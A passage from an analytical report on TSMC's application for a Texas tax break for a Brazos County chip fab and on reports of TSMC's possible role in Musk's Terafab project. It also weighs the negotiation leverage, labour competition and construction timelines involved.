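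In its application, TSMC nevertheless maintains that Texas would be at a clear disadvantage to Arizona without the tax break. 黃 reports that the company is also considering another site in Arizona, where it already has staff, suppliers and infrastructure. *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) describes further expansion in Arizona as a low priority for now. Arizona is a plausible alternative, but it is less plausible that a 1.6% saving would determine which state TSMC chooses.

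TSMC had to make an argument like this to get the money. JETI applicants must consider sites in more than one state, as Community Impact (2024) explained in an article about earlier applications. The comptroller's office declined to recommend one project that had no competing site elsewhere. Terafab went through the same process. In recommending it, the Texas Comptroller found that SpaceX would not make the investment in Texas without the agreement. Musk had already launched the project in Texas, so the test can't be very hard to pass.

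The application commits TSMC to very little. TSMC had to pay a $30,000 fee, but any duty to invest or hire would begin only with a signed agreement. The required number of jobs can also be small. The Texas Comptroller's *Current Agreements* lists a $1.7 billion jet-fuel plant that has to create only 75 jobs, so TSMC's minimum could be well below the 2,099 it forecasts.

KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) reported that the school board was due to hold a public hearing on 10 December on the tax break and a 3,232-acre zone where it could apply. The board and the governor must both approve any agreement, and TSMC could still decide not to build. The county is considering further local tax breaks to attract TSMC, according to 謝. TSMC told the *Houston Business Journal* that it had filed to be open with the community while it evaluated the investment.

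The filing is still more informative than the anonymous reports in September. TSMC has chosen a site, prepared a budget for it and published a construction schedule. These steps cost little compared with a fab, but they show more preparation than anything either side has published about a TSMC role in Terafab.

### The November report that Musk might give way

Between Wei's call and the news from Brazos County, DIGITIMES reported that Musk was reconsidering who should run Terafab. Seyfferth wrote on 2 November that TSMC might build and operate the factory after all. Phoenix Technology reported the next day that Musk was reassessing how to proceed and might negotiate with TSMC again, this time about more than renting out part of the site.

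The new talks could cover control of the factory, joint investment, technology and advanced packaging. TSMC might take main responsibility for building and running the fab, but the shareholdings, the size of each side's investment and the division of work were still undecided. Seyfferth describes Musk as retreating from his hard line, which is a stronger claim than Phoenix Technology's that he might reopen the question.

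Phoenix Technology attributes the report to sources in the supply chain, which usually means companies that sell equipment, materials or construction services to chipmakers. These suppliers often learn about a new fab early because they have to quote prices for the work. They would know if TSMC had asked about delivering machines to Texas, but would be less likely to know what Musk had offered Wei.

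The suppliers could also have mixed up the two Texas projects. TSMC was probably preparing its Brazos County application in October, and may already have filed it. A supplier asked to price a TSMC fab in that part of Texas, without being given an address, could easily have assumed it was for Terafab. This is only a guess, but it would explain why suppliers expected TSMC to build and run a Texas fab even though Musk had ruled that out less than a month earlier.

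There are also good reasons the report might be true. Musk has changed Terafab's location, size and cost within a year, and he still needs experienced engineers and a manufacturing process that works. If he let TSMC run the first building, he could get chips from a proven node while his own staff prepared to run a later building. He would have to accept Wei's condition for the first building and give up modifying its machines, but he could still pursue those plans elsewhere on the site.

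Intel would have more to lose. If TSMC ran the first building with its own process, Intel's 14A process would have to wait for a later phase. Packaging has been Intel's obvious fallback, but it could lose that first-phase work too, since DIGITIMES lists packaging among the subjects TSMC and Musk might discuss.

The report is weak evidence that Musk had changed his mind and somewhat better evidence that talks were continuing. It doesn't outweigh his 7 October statement that his companies would build and run the fab.

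### How the Brazos plan affects the negotiation

TSMC can bargain harder with Musk if it has its own land in neighboring Brazos County. There it would own the building, run the production line and sell to any customer without needing a landlord's permission. Terafab might still offer TSMC an earlier start and a tax credit, but the first advantage could disappear if SpaceX fell behind schedule, and the second if Congress extended the credit.

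A TSMC fab nearby would also be useful to Musk, but not soon. SpaceX wants to start launching computing satellites as early as 2028, three years before the Brazos fab would open. Tesla and SpaceX would also have to compete with Apple, Nvidia and others for the fab's wafers, unless they guaranteed purchases well in advance. The plan would therefore do little to ease the shortage that Musk gave as his reason for building Terafab.

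The two sites would also compete for workers. TSMC expects to employ more than 9,800 people during construction, and SpaceX would be building next door for much of the same period. Electricians and pipefitters who can work to cleanroom standards are scarce, and TSMC has already had trouble finding enough in Arizona. Once the fabs opened, both companies would want the same technicians and process engineers. A TSMC engineer could then join Musk's companies without moving, which gives TSMC another reason to be careful about what it shares.

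Being close together could also help both companies. Suppliers of gases, chemicals and spare parts would be more willing to open depots in the area if they had two large customers within a short drive. TSMC has relied on this kind of cluster in Taiwan for decades. SpaceX would probably gain more at first, because TSMC's suppliers know what a leading-edge fab needs.

### Construction and contracts by early December

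Musk's smaller fab in Austin is still going ahead, although the governor left it out of his August announcement. According to Phoenix Technology, Tesla began building a research fab in April on the north campus of its Texas car factory. Musk planned to have a first test chip in May or June 2027 and hoped to reach volume production in the second half of 2028. He admitted that this timetable was very aggressive and that lithography scanners and other machines would be hard to get.

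A test chip by mid-2027 is possible. A research fab needs only one or two machines of each type, and a first chip can be a simple circuit that proves the main steps work. Volume production in 2028 is much less likely. That would leave only 14 to 18 months after the test chip, while TSMC is allowing about two years for A14. If Musk's team is using Intel's 14A and Intel follows the later of the two schedules reported for that process, the team would also have to reach volume production before Intel does.

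It isn't clear which building the 2028 date refers to. The Austin fab is meant for research, so any volume production there would be small. SpaceX was still filing for construction permits for the Grimes County site in early December, and its tax forecasts show very little there before 2028. By Wei's estimate of construction times, a building started in December 2026 would not be ready before the end of 2028, and the operator would then have to ramp up production.

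Neither TSMC nor Musk's companies had announced an agreement by early December. Phoenix Technology reported on 3 November that even the basic terms were still open. TSMC's executives will probably face questions about both Texas projects on their next quarterly call, normally held in mid-January. The tax credit deadline will have passed by then.
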